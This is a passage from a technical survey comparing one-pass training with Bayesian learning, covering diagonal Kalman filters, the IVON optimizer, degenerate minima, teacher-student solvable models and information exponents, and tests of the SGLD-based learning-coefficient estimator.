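A quadratic loss with two weights shows why the off-diagonal entries matter. Suppose each weight has curvature 1 and the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is 0.99. The loss then has curvature 1.99 when the weights move together and 0.01 when they move in opposite directions. After n examples, the exact posterior has variance 100/n along the flatter direction. A diagonal filter has variance 1/n in both directions, which is too small by a factor of 100 along the flatter one (own calculation).

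The error also slows learning. With no drift, a diagonal filter uses a gain of 1/n, so it learns the flatter direction as slowly as the 1/k learning rate did at the same curvature. After a million examples, about 87% of the starting distance in that direction remains, although the filter's standard deviation is 0.001. The full filter would have removed almost all of that distance (own calculation). Adding drift speeds up learning considerably by keeping the gain from shrinking, but the filter still leaves out the correlation.

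### A variational optimizer at scale

Variational methods average derivatives over the belief instead of taking them all at its mean. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) tested one called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*. At each step, IVON draws weights from a diagonal Gaussian and computes the gradient at those weights. If the loss is curved, the gradient changes in proportion to the weights' displacement from the mean. Multiplying the gradient by the displacement and dividing by the variance therefore gives an estimate of the curvature. IVON averages these estimates over many steps and divides the gradient by the average, without taking a square root.

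They trained three GPT-2 language models on 49.2 billion tokens of web text and compared the results with AdamW's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Parameters | AdamW perplexity | IVON perplexity | Reduction in loss, nats (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 |

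IVON's gains are consistent, but training with it takes longer. The smallest model took 18.5 hours with IVON and 15.0 with AdamW, and the middle one took 44.7 and 37.5, so AdamW could have run for about a fifth more steps in the same time. Shen and colleagues chose IVON's settings by a search on a smaller model and took AdamW's from earlier work, which may also have favoured IVON. They trained for several epochs, so their results are not evidence about training in a single pass.

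An ImageNet experiment separates the benefit of IVON as an optimizer from the benefit of averaging over its posterior. A residual network trained with AdamW had a test loss of 1.018. With IVON, the loss was 0.884 at the posterior mean, and averaging predictions over 64 draws from the posterior lowered it to 0.869. The mean, a single parameter vector, therefore gave about nine tenths of the improvement (own calculation). Averaging helped calibration more, reducing the calibration error from 0.035 at the mean to 0.022.

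Some evidence suggests that the learned variances are informative. Shen and colleagues used them to estimate how each prediction would change if the network had not trained on that example. The resulting loss estimate followed the test loss during training on ImageNet, including before the end, while a similar estimate from AdamW fell close to zero. An earlier version of IVON, with a mixture of five Gaussians, won both tracks of a 2021 competition that compared predictions with those of a reference posterior computed using a large amount of compute.

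IVON's variance, however, is 1/(N(ĥ + δ)), where ĥ is the averaged curvature, δ is the weight decay and N is normally the size of the full training set, not the number of examples seen so far. In the ImageNet run N was 1,281,167 from the first step, so the standard deviation was already about 0.004 before the network had seen an image (own calculation). N is an input the experimenter chooses, much like nβ in the estimator of λ, so one can't use the width of the belief to measure how much information one pass has left in the weights.

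### Degenerate minima

If the precision of a Gaussian belief grows in proportion to n in every direction, its volume shrinks as n^(−d/2), which gives the regular coefficient d/2. This coefficient is too large at a degenerate minimum.

A Gaussian can still have the right volume at some degenerate minima. For the loss w⁴, the posterior is about n^(−1/4) wide, and a Gaussian of that width gives the correct ¼ log n term. But a filter that relies on the curvature at its mean can't reach this width, because the curvature at w = 0 is zero and the precision there never grows (own calculation).

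When the minima form a curve, even the best Gaussian gives the wrong coefficient. Consider the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², which does not change if one weight doubles and the other halves. Its minima lie along a hyperbola, and λ = ½. A Gaussian centred near (1, 1) can stretch along the tangent, but at a distance s along it, the tangent is about s² from the hyperbola and the loss is of order s⁴. The Gaussian can therefore be only about n^(−1/4) long, and it is about n^(−1/2) wide across the curve. A diagonal Gaussian cannot be aligned with the tangent, so both of its widths shrink as n^(−1/2) (own calculation).

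| Distribution around the minima of (w₁w₂ − 1)² | Coefficient of log n |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | ½ |
| Best Gaussian with a full covariance | ¾ |
| Best Gaussian with a diagonal covariance | 1 |

At n = 5.93 trillion, the diagonal Gaussian overstates the free energy by about 14.7 nats for this one symmetry (own calculation). Every rectified-linear unit in a network has the same kind of rescaling symmetry.

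The extended Kalman filter fails on this loss in a different way. If its mean stays at (1, 1), the examples provide no information along the tangent to the hyperbola, so the belief stays as wide as the prior in that direction. This gives the correct coefficient, ½, but the belief extends along a straight line instead of the hyperbola. With a prior variance of 1, weights drawn from the belief have an expected excess loss of about 0.75, however many examples the filter has processed (own calculation).

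Khan and Rue extend their rule to mixtures of Gaussians, which could cover the hyperbola in short pieces. The number of pieces would have to grow as n^(1/4), reaching roughly 1,560 at n = 5.93 trillion, or about 1,560^k with k independent symmetries of this kind (own calculation).

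## Solvable models: one-pass learning compared with the Bayesian optimum

In some artificial learning problems, theorists can calculate how well a one-pass learner and an exact Bayesian learner would each do with the same examples. A known network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce the labels.

The simplest teacher is a perceptron, which outputs yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Let α be the number of examples divided by the number of inputs. When α is large, the Bayesian learner's error rate falls as 0.442/α, according to *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*. The classic perceptron rule shifts the student's weights after each mistake. If the student sees each example once, its error rate falls as α^(−1/3), according to *Analysis of ensemble learning using simple perceptrons based on online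 learning theory*. If it goes through a fixed set of examples until it classifies them all correctly, the rate falls as 1/α, according to the review *Neural Networks*. To halve its error rate, the one-pass student therefore needs eight times as many examples, while the other two learners need twice as many (own calculation).

### Teacher-student networks and their plateaus

Two-layer networks behave less simply. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) studies a student network with K hidden units learning from a teacher network with M. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of N random Gaussian inputs and applies a nonlinear activation function. The student takes one gradient step on the squared error for each new example.

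A few summary variables, called overlaps, are enough to follow the training. The overlap of two hidden units is the inner product of their weight vectors divided by N. For a new Gaussian input, the weighted sums of all the units are jointly Gaussian, and the overlaps are their covariances. The population loss therefore depends on the first-layer weights only through the overlaps, and so does the average change in the overlaps at each step. This gives a closed set of differential equations for the overlaps. With 784 inputs and four hidden units each in the student and teacher, the student has 3,136 first-layer weights but only 26 overlaps change (own calculation). The argument holds only for fresh examples, because they are independent of the weights.

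Physicists, including David Saad and Sara Solla in 1995, derived these equations heuristically. Goldt and colleagues proved that, over any fixed number of examples per input, the true overlaps differ from the equations' solution by order 1/√N. One simulated run with 784 inputs agreed closely with the equations.

The equations predict that the loss falls at first and then plateaus while every student unit has about the same overlap with every teacher unit. The loss drops sharply when each student unit specializes in one teacher unit. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, explain that this symmetric state is an unstable fixed point, from which small initial differences between units grow exponentially. Since random starting weights give differences of order 1/√N, the plateau lengthens in proportion to log N (own calculation).

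A similar transition occurs at equilibrium. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* finds that large students sampled from a Gibbs distribution over a fixed training set switch abruptly to specialized units at a critical number of examples, because of the same symmetry between hidden units. However, the length of the one-pass plateau depends on the update rule. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* reports that optimized one-pass rules vastly shorten it. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada find no plateau for natural gradient descent with a very low learning rate. Since natural gradient descent is equivalent to a Kalman filter, a learner that tracks its uncertainty can avoid a plateau that slows ordinary gradient descent on the same stream of data.

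One-pass and Bayesian learning also treat superfluous units differently. Goldt and colleagues train a student with L more hidden units than its teacher, using sigmoidal activations and fixed output weights. If the labels contain noise of variance σ² and the learning rate η is small and constant, the error levels off at about

(σ²η/2π)(L + M/√3)

so each superfluous unit adds √3 times as much error as a useful one. In the Bayesian formula, two superfluous units together add no more to λ than one useful unit, because they can cancel each other for any weights of equal size and opposite sign (own calculation). The Bayesian error also continues to fall as 1/n.

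### The information exponent

The largest gaps appear when the label depends on a single unknown direction. Let the label be y = f(z), where z = θ·x, the input x has d independent Gaussian components and θ is a unit vector. The student is given f and estimates θ with a unit vector w. The overlap m = w·θ measures its progress and equals 1 when w = θ.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) expands f in Hermite polynomials. The first few after the constant are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, which are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. If u_j is the coefficient of the normalized polynomial of degree j, the population loss is a constant minus 2Σu_j²m^j. The information exponent k is the lowest degree above zero with a non-zero coefficient. For f = z³ it is 1, because the expansion z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z includes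 a degree-1 term. Subtracting 3z from f removes that term and raises the exponent to 3.

A random starting vector has an overlap m of about 1/√d with θ. When m is small, the loss changes as m^k, so its slope is proportional to m^(k−1) and the signal is weakest at the start. With d = 1,000 and k = 3, the starting overlap is about 0.03 and the slope is about a thousandth of its size near m = 1.

Noise lengthens the delay. With learning rate η, each step changes m by about ηm^(k−1) on average, plus a random error of order η. For k of 3 or more, the average drift alone would need about d^((k−2)/2)/η steps to make m large. Over T steps the random errors add up to about η√T, which must stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d, so η can be at most 1/√(dT). Together, these requirements give T of about d^(k−1) (own calculation). Ben Arous and colleagues prove this threshold up to logarithmic factors,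 for learning rates within that limit. For k = 1 and k = 2, they find thresholds of about d and d log d steps.

| Target f(z) | k | Examples for one-pass SGD | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | d | 1,000 |
| z² | 2 | d log d | 6,900 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 1,000,000 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |

These counts leave out constant factors, which can be large. In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues used 90 million examples, or ten times d², for z³ − 3z. Almost all went into reaching a sizeable overlap. Runs that started at m = 0.5 converged after far fewer examples, whatever the exponent. The ODE method for fixed dimension does not account for the early examples because it neglects the initial search, when the noise in each step exceeds the drift.

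### What a Bayesian learner needs

A Bayesian needs only about d examples to learn any of these targets. The number of clearly different directions in d dimensions grows as e^(Cd) for some constant C, and each example reduces the odds of a wrong direction by a constant factor on average, so about d examples are enough to rule out every wrong direction except −θ when f is even (own calculation). *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) proves that a brute-force search succeeds with about d/ε² examples, where ε is the allowed error in the direction. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) calculates the exact Bayes-optimal error when the number of examples is proportional to d. For z³ − 3z at d = 1,000, one-pass SGD needs roughly a million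 examples and the Bayesian roughly a thousand.

The learning coefficient λ does not reflect this difference, because it depends on the loss near its minimum, while k depends on the loss where training starts. If the labels have Gaussian noise, the loss at w = θ curves upwards in all d − 1 directions on the sphere, so λ = (d − 1)/2 for every target in the table. After 100,000 examples at d = 1,000, λ/n is 0.005 nats for each target. But one-pass SGD on z³ − 3z needs about d², or a million, examples, so it would still be near its starting overlap (own calculation).

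The number of examples a Bayesian needs does not reflect how much computation the posterior takes. Damian and colleagues define a generative exponent k*, the smallest information exponent obtainable by transforming the labels. They give evidence that efficient algorithms need about d^(k*/2) examples when k* exceeds 2, and they construct smooth targets with any value of k*. With k* = 4 and d = 1,000, that is again about a million examples, even if the algorithm reuses them. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, find a similar gap for two-layer networks, where the best efficient algorithm they tested fails in some regimes where a Bayesian could learn the target. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that heavy label noise can create large gaps even for targets that seem easy by their generative exponent.

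For z³ − 3z, however, k* is 1. The label y is uncorrelated with z, but y³ is correlated with it, and the average of y³z is 324 (own calculation). An efficient learner that used y³ in place of y could find θ with about d examples. The factor of a thousand therefore comes from the limited information that one-pass gradient descent on the squared loss can extract from each label.

### A second step on the same examples

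Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) found in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that gradient descent can transform the labels by itself if it uses a batch twice. With 5,000 inputs and a batch of 15,000 examples, two steps on the same batch produced a clear overlap with the direction of the cubic target, while one-pass training with a new batch at each step produced none.

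Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, explain the mechanism with one hidden unit that starts at w = 0. Considering only the part of the gradient that involves the label, the first step on an example (x, y) gives

w₁ = ησ′(0)yx

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. If the second step uses the same example, it adds

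ηyσ′(w₁·x)x = ηyσ′(ησ′(0)|x|²y)x

The label now appears both inside σ′ and in front of it. If σ′ contains a quadratic term, the product contains y³, which is correlated with z for the cubic target. The second step therefore moves w towards θ, even though the first step only stored the labels in the weights without visibly increasing the overlap.

A new example x′ doesn't have this effect, because the quantity inside σ′ would depend on x·x′, which is typically about √d, instead of on |x|², which is about d. At d = 1,000 this quantity would be about thirty times smaller, and it would contain the old label instead of the new one (own calculation).

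Lee and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial of a single direction from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm takes two steps on each batch before drawing a new one, trains the layers one after the other, and uses specially chosen activation functions. They also trained an ordinary network with 1,024 rectified-linear units on the cubic target. Full-batch training, which reused the same examples, reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while one-pass SGD had not found the direction even with about d² examples.

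The batch can be as small as one example. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a student taking two successive steps on each example finds the direction of a polynomial target with at most about d(log d)² examples, and extends the result to polynomials that depend on several directions. Some targets remain hard, including sparse parities, whose label is the product of the signs of a few inputs.

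These theorems are direct evidence that one-pass and many-pass training can differ qualitatively. With the same loss and model, using each example a second time changes the power of d in the number of examples required.

### How much of the advantage comes from reuse

Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* that one-pass SGD would gain just as much from a suitably modified loss. A second step is therefore one way to transform the labels, so it helps less when the learner already receives them in a better form.

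They also study targets for which transforming the labels does not help. An even function such as z² gives the same label for θ and −θ, so no transformation can reduce its exponent below 2. For z², full-batch gradient flow on the correlation between prediction and label needs about d log d examples, the same as one-pass SGD, because a few examples with very large labels dominate the gradient in smaller training sets. Capping the quadratic function reduces the full-batch requirement to about d examples, while one-pass SGD still needs d log d. This benefit comes from reuse itself, but the factor log d is only 6.9 at d = 1,000.

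Language models already receive their labels in a more useful form, because the next token is a category and the gradient of the log-probability loss uses a separate indicator for each possible token. Any transformation of a label with finitely many values is a weighted sum of such indicators, so a network with varied output weights already applies a transformation the first time it uses an example (own calculation). The large gain for the cubic target may therefore not carry over to next-token prediction.

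Measurements on language models show no comparable gain either. In the cubic problem at d = 1,000, using a thousand examples a second time can replace about a million new ones. In Chai and Xiong's language models, a token in the second epoch was worth roughly one new token. The label-transforming mechanism needs the first step on an example to noticeably change the network's output on that example, but these experiments repeated text across epochs rather than in consecutive steps, and each token shared its batch with many others.

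### Many features, depth and realistic data

A language model learns many features at once, but most of these results cover one direction or a small fixed number. Zhou and colleagues let the number of hidden units K grow in proportion to the number of inputs. There are then too many overlaps to follow individually, so Zhou and colleagues track their distribution.

Their student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function collectively, without matching individual units. The units specialize only after about

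K^r/(log K)^(r−2)

examples, where r is the lowest degree above 2 in the Hermite expansion of the activation function. Learning the simpler parts first speeds up specialization by a constant factor, because it removes some of the noise from the gradient. Bayes-optimal students in this regime go through their learning transitions when the number of examples is proportional to the number of parameters, or about K². With K = 1,000, as many inputs and r = 3, the two counts are roughly 145 million and 1 million, leaving out constants. For rectified-linear units r is 4, which raises the first count to about 21 billion (own calculation). The gap in the number of examples thus persists when the network learns many features, at least for this kind of teacher.

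Zhou and colleagues still assume two layers, independent Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and fixed output weights. They derive the specialization time by approximation instead of proving it. They also cite earlier work showing that correlations between the relevant directions can lower the effective information exponent and speed up learning, so these counts may be too pessimistic for structured data.

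Work on deeper networks is at an earlier stage. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) simulates students with two hidden layers (32 and 16 units) but only three inputs. It copies the first and last weight matrices from the teacher and trains only the middle one. This isolates one layer's dynamics, so it cannot show how several layers learn features together.

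None of these studies analyses Adam. In the single-direction models, all coordinates of the gradient have about the same typical size during the initial search, so Adam's rescaling would mainly change the effective learning rate (own calculation). It would therefore probably not remove the slow start there, although it could matter more for inputs with very different scales.

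## Tests of the learning-coefficient estimator

The estimate λ̂ depends on an average over the localized Gibbs posterior. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so a random walk through parameter space is used to approximate it. An estimate can therefore be wrong because even the exact average would give the wrong value for λ, or because the walk has not sampled the posterior properly.

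### The algorithm

Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. The walk starts at w*. At each step the program draws a batch of m examples, records the batch loss, computes its gradient g and applies

w ← w − (s/2)[nβg + γ(w − w*)] + √s z

where s is the step size and z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The gradient term moves w towards lower loss, the penalty term pulls it back to w*, and the noise pushes it in random directions. If the steps are small and the walk is long, w visits each region about as often as the localized posterior prescribes.

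After T steps, the program averages the recorded losses, usually leaving out an early stretch called the burn-in. It then subtracts L_n(w*), the loss at w*, and multiplies the difference by nβ to get the estimate λ̂. For example, if nβ = 1,000, the average loss is 2.35, and the loss at w* is 2.30, then λ̂ = 1,000 × (2.35 − 2.30) = 50. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

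The theory behind the procedure is incomplete even for a perfect sampler. Lau and colleagues show that, at β = 1/log n, n times the average loss has the same two leading terms as the free energy under the penalty. They only conjecture that the coefficient of log n in this free energy equals λ under suitable conditions on γ.

### Settings and the errors they cause

| Setting | Effect if too small | Effect if too large |
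|---|---|---|
| Step size s | The walk explores too little, and λ̂ is usually too low | Numerical error makes λ̂ too high, or the walk diverges |
| Number of steps T | λ̂ is usually too low | Only the cost increases |
| Localization strength γ | The walk can leave for a region of lower loss | The penalty hides the loss, and λ̂ shrinks towards zero |
| Product nβ | Only sharply curved directions count | A small remaining slope can dominate λ̂ |
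| Batch size m | Gradient noise widens the walk | Only the cost increases |

Lau and colleagues consider the step size s the most important setting. In a direction with curvature h and no penalty, a long walk contributes ½/(1 − snβh/4) to λ̂ instead of ½, and the walk diverges once snβh reaches 4 (own calculation). Cai checked the equivalent formula on the loss w² at two step sizes. The formula predicts 0.526 and 0.556, and the walks gave 0.528 and 0.555.

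Lau and colleagues choose the step size s for a network using a test from a related sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which rejects some proposed steps to correct numerical error. They recommend a step size at which MALA would accept 90 to 95% of steps on average. The test detects steps that are too large for the sharpest directions, but a walk can pass it even if it has barely moved along the flat directions.

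The batch size matters because the error in g acts as extra noise. If a single example's gradient has variance C in some direction, the variance added by using batches is a fraction s(nβ)²C/(4m) of the variance of the noise the sampler adds on purpose. For C = 1, this fraction is about 0.0005 at the settings Lau and colleagues used for an image classifier, and 0.24 at those Cai used for handwritten-digit networks (own calculation).

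Lau and colleagues also compared SGLD with MALA, which uses the full dataset at every step, on a network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, which supports using batches in SGLD. However, both samplers started at the same parameter and used the same step size, so they could have missed the same flat directions.

The recommended range for γ is 1 to 10. If a walk diverges or falls to a lower loss, Lau and colleagues suggest reducing the step size and lengthening the walk rather than raising γ.

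### The walk may not reach equilibrium

The sampler has the same difficulty as training itself: it may stop before it has forgotten its starting point. Suppose that the walk starts at an exact minimum and has no penalty, and measure its length by t = nβsT/2, the time for which gradient flow on the loss would have run. In a direction with curvature h, the variance of the walk grows from zero towards its final value, and after time t the direction contributes

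½(1 − exp(−2ht))

to the estimate. With curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 and t = 50, the three contributions are 0.500, 0.316 and 0.005. The estimate at the end of the walk is about 0.82, while the full value is 1.5. Averaging over the whole walk instead gives 0.68 (own calculation).

The usual remedy is to lengthen the walk until the recorded loss stops rising. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow rise can indicate a significant underestimate. In the example, the estimate reaches 1.05 at t = 500. It rises by only 0.005 over the last tenth of that walk, while nβ times the loss fluctuates by about 1 from moment to moment. The loss would therefore look flat while the estimate was still 30% below its full value of 1.5. The estimate would not come within 1% of that value until t ≈ 17,500 (own calculation).

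A short walk resembles a long walk with a strong penalty. A direction that the short walk has barely explored contributes about ½nβhsT, as it would after a long walk with a penalty of strength 1/(sT). If 1/(sT) is much larger than γ, the length of the walk determines which directions count, and changing γ has little effect.

In one example, Cai tested the estimator on the loss w₁²w₂², using 100,000 steps, nβ = 10,000 and several penalty strengths. The "exact" column below uses Cai's approximation for a penalty centred on the crossing point (own calculation). The sampled values come from walks that used the true minimum loss as the reference loss.

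| γ | Exact estimate | Sampled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.387 |
| 0.25 | 0.430 | 0.397 |
| 0.04 | 0.444 | 0.394 |
| 0.0004 | 0.463 | 0.394 |

The sampled values vary by about 0.06 between trials, so the gaps between the columns are not conclusive. But the sampled estimate stays the same as γ falls from 0.04 to 0.0004, while the exact one keeps rising towards ½. Noise alone would move this walk only about 1 unit along an axis, while the weakest penalty lets it move about 50 (own calculation). An estimate that doesn't change with γ may therefore only mean that the walk was too short for the penalty to affect it.

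### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so its minima are highly degenerate. Aoyagi published a formula for its learning coefficient in 2024, which makes these networks the most realistic setting where estimates can be checked against a known value.

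Lau and colleagues generated random networks of six sizes. They drew the matrix entries from a Gaussian distribution and lowered the rank of about half the matrices. They then used each network to label random inputs without noise, so the network is an exact minimum of the loss. They ran SGLD from that minimum with γ = 1 and batches of 500, and discarded the first 90% of each walk.

| Parameters (order of magnitude) | Hidden layers | Step size s | Steps T | Networks | 1/(sT) (own calculation) |
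|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 | 400 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 | 1,000 |

The estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely across the whole range. Lau and colleagues plot the errors but give no average. Some walks diverged, and the acceptance rates varied widely between networks of the same size, because a whole group of networks had to share the same settings.

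In a second test, Lau and colleagues started from parameters found by 50,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and the estimates were no less accurate. This addresses the worry that the same data then determine both w* and the loss around it, and shows that the estimator doesn't need an exactly constructed minimum. But the networks could fit their noiseless labels perfectly, and they treat the trained parameters as minima. At nβ ≈ 72,000, the value for the largest networks, a network whose loss could still fall by 0.01 would have an estimate about 720 too low after a long walk with a weak penalty (own calculation). The test therefore provides little evidence about models that stop training while the loss is still falling.

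The comparison also assumes that all global minima of a deep linear network have about the same coefficient. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest of these coefficients. Lau and colleagues don't expect large differences but say that they don't know. The difference can be substantial, for example with three 100 × 100 matrices, two of them invertible and one of rank 10. Near this point, the entries of the product can serve as 10,000 of the 30,000 coordinates, and the loss is quadratic in those and independent of the rest, so the local coefficient is 5,000. Aoyagi's formula gives 3,650 (own calculation), so an accurate local estimate would be 37% above the formula's value. This gap is small on the main plot, which spans several powers of ten. The plot is therefore better evidence that the estimator gets the order of magnitude right than that it is accurate to within a few per cent.

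Linear networks are probably also an easy case for the sampler. The inputs ranged from −10 to 10, which makes every curvature about 33 times larger than it would be with inputs of unit variance. The sampler can reach equilibrium in few steps when curvatures are large. The recommended settings came largely from experience with these same networks, so a different architecture would be a more independent test.

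For ordinary networks, λ is usually unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against it. Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with γ = 1 but 1/(sT) of about 1,700. With these settings and the default β, a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes less than 3% of the ½ it should contribute (own calculation). Lau and colleagues say these estimates can't be calibrated and recommend comparing values only between similar models with the same sampler settings.

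An optimizer called entropy-SGD minimizes the localized free energy, so it should find parameters with a lower learning coefficient than ordinary gradient descent. In 80 training runs with each optimizer on handwritten digits, the estimated coefficients were lower for entropy-SGD. Estimates for both optimizers were on the order of 1,000, for networks with 1.9 million parameters.

The test closest to language-model training used ten small transformers with 3.3 million parameters, each trained in one pass on about 5 billion tokens. Their final estimates were very similar. γ was 100 and 1/(sT) was about 5, counting one step per recorded draw, so the penalty limited the walk more than the walk's length did (own calculation). The penalty may therefore account for some of the agreement.

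### Walks that find a lower loss

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the estimator on a nonlinear network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs all six. Only one input is non-zero at a time. Each input has a weight vector in the plane, and at many critical points these vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon.

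They could derive λ exactly for three critical points with low loss. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across walks.

| Critical point | Loss | Exact λ | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.71 (0.85) |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.91 (1.27) |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.03 (0.59) |

The estimates are 6 to 17% too high. The network has 18 parameters, so no minimum can have a coefficient above 9, yet two of the three estimates exceed that limit (own calculation). With errors this large, the estimator gives roughly the right number of constrained directions but can't distinguish coefficients that differ by only 1/2 or 1.

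The learning coefficient was harder to estimate at critical points with higher loss. If the step size was too large, the walk could leave the starting point and drop to another critical point with lower loss, which made the estimate negative. A smaller step size prevented this but required more steps. Since one can't predict which critical points a training run will visit, Chen and colleagues used the same settings throughout each run and accepted some negative values. They report that the estimates still ranked the critical points correctly.

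For their table of 18 critical points, they instead chose the step size by hand for each group of points with similar loss. They ran ten walks of 10,000 steps at each point and discarded any walk in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. Step sizes ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁷ at the highest-loss points to 5 × 10⁻⁵ at the lowest-loss points. At the default β, a direction with curvature 0.01 would count for about 3% of its full contribution at the highest-loss points and 95% at the lowest-loss points (own calculation). The low estimates at high-loss points could therefore partly reflect the smaller steps. Exact coefficients are mostly missing except at the three points above, so we cannot determine from the table how large this effect is.

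The discarding rule is reasonable when we know that w* is a critical point and want to describe its surroundings. It is risky for a model that hasn't finished training, because it removes the evidence that w* is not a minimum and makes the estimate look more normal.

Hoogland and colleagues nonetheless used the estimator at every stage of training, citing Chen and colleagues as a precedent, and obtained stable estimates "given sufficiently strong localization". The quadratic formula and Chen and Murfet's mode theorem could each explain that stability.

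### A negative estimate that depends on the noise level

*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* tests a different sampler on a network trained with fresh data. The network has two hidden layers of 50 units and is trained to solve a heat equation. Its loss is the average squared amount by which it violates the equation, computed on new random points at each of the 50,000 training steps. To estimate λ, the study runs the No-U-Turn Sampler, which adjusts its own step size, on a fixed set of 256 points with γ = 1.

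Late in training, the estimated learning coefficient was about 9.5 for three batch sizes, two learning rates and several random starting points, even though the final parameters differed greatly. Early estimates were smaller and sometimes negative, which the study attributes to unfinished training.

Turning the squared error into a log-probability requires choosing a noise level σ and dividing the error by 2σ². Lowering σ from 1 to 0.1 therefore has the same effect on the sampler as raising nβ a hundredfold. The estimates were slightly higher at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 1. At σ = 0.01 they were often negative, and that setting was rejected.

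That choice removed the most sensitive check on convergence. A squared error cannot be negative, so the estimate cannot fall below −nβ/(2σ²) times the squared error at w*. One of the trained networks had a final squared error of 1.85 × 10⁻⁵. If it had the same error on the 256 points, its estimate could be no lower than −0.0004 at σ = 1, −0.04 at σ = 0.1 and −4.3 at σ = 0.01 (own calculation). At σ = 1, the estimate would therefore have been positive or almost exactly zero even if the network had been far from a minimum in relative terms. The consistent value of 9.5 is not evidence that training had converged, though it may well describe how many directions affect the solution at that resolution.

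### Does the estimate stay constant as nβ changes?

In the theory, λ̂ approaches a constant as nβ grows, so if the estimate stayed level over a range of nβ, that would be good evidence that it measures λ. A network's curvatures can make that range hard to reach. Suppose 1,000 directions have curvatures spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁶ to 1, and let γ = 100. The true coefficient at the minimum is 500. In the last column, the loss also has a slope along one direction with curvature 0.001, so it could still fall by 0.0001. All values are for a perfect sampler (own calculation).

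| nβ | λ̂ at the minimum | λ̂ with 0.0001 of loss still to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 100,000 | 250 | 242 |
| 10 million | 413 | −587 |
| 1 billion | 497 | about −99,500 |

At the minimum, the estimate rises by about 80 for every tenfold increase in nβ until almost all the curvatures are above the cutoff. With the slope, the estimate never comes near 500. It follows the first column at low nβ, where the penalty keeps most of the flat directions from adding to the estimate, and it turns negative before nβ is high enough for them to do so. For a model that is still improving, there may be no nβ at which the estimate is both unaffected by the slope and close to a learning coefficient.

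Few studies have swept nβ on trained networks. In the heat-equation study, the estimate changed little over the first hundredfold increase in nβ, then was often negative. Cai instead varied the width of the Gaussian penalty, which is equivalent at a minimum of a quadratic loss because only the ratio nβ/γ matters there. Each doubling of the width divides γ by four. On digit classifiers after 100 epochs, three doublings raised the variance-based estimate from 70 to 228, 564 and then 894, with no sign of levelling off. Cai notes that part of the change may come from the sampler, because the step size stayed fixed. These estimates depend strongly on scale, so a single value is hard to interpret without its nβ, γ, step size and number of steps.

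### Correcting the noise and rescaling the steps

The variance-based estimator, (nβ)² Var[L_n(w)], can be too large when the loss comes from batches, because the recorded loss varies between batches even if w does not move, and the factor (nβ)² amplifies this variation. In a test on w² with artificial evaluation noise, the uncorrected estimator returned 6.83 instead of about ½, and the noise contributed 6.25 of that.

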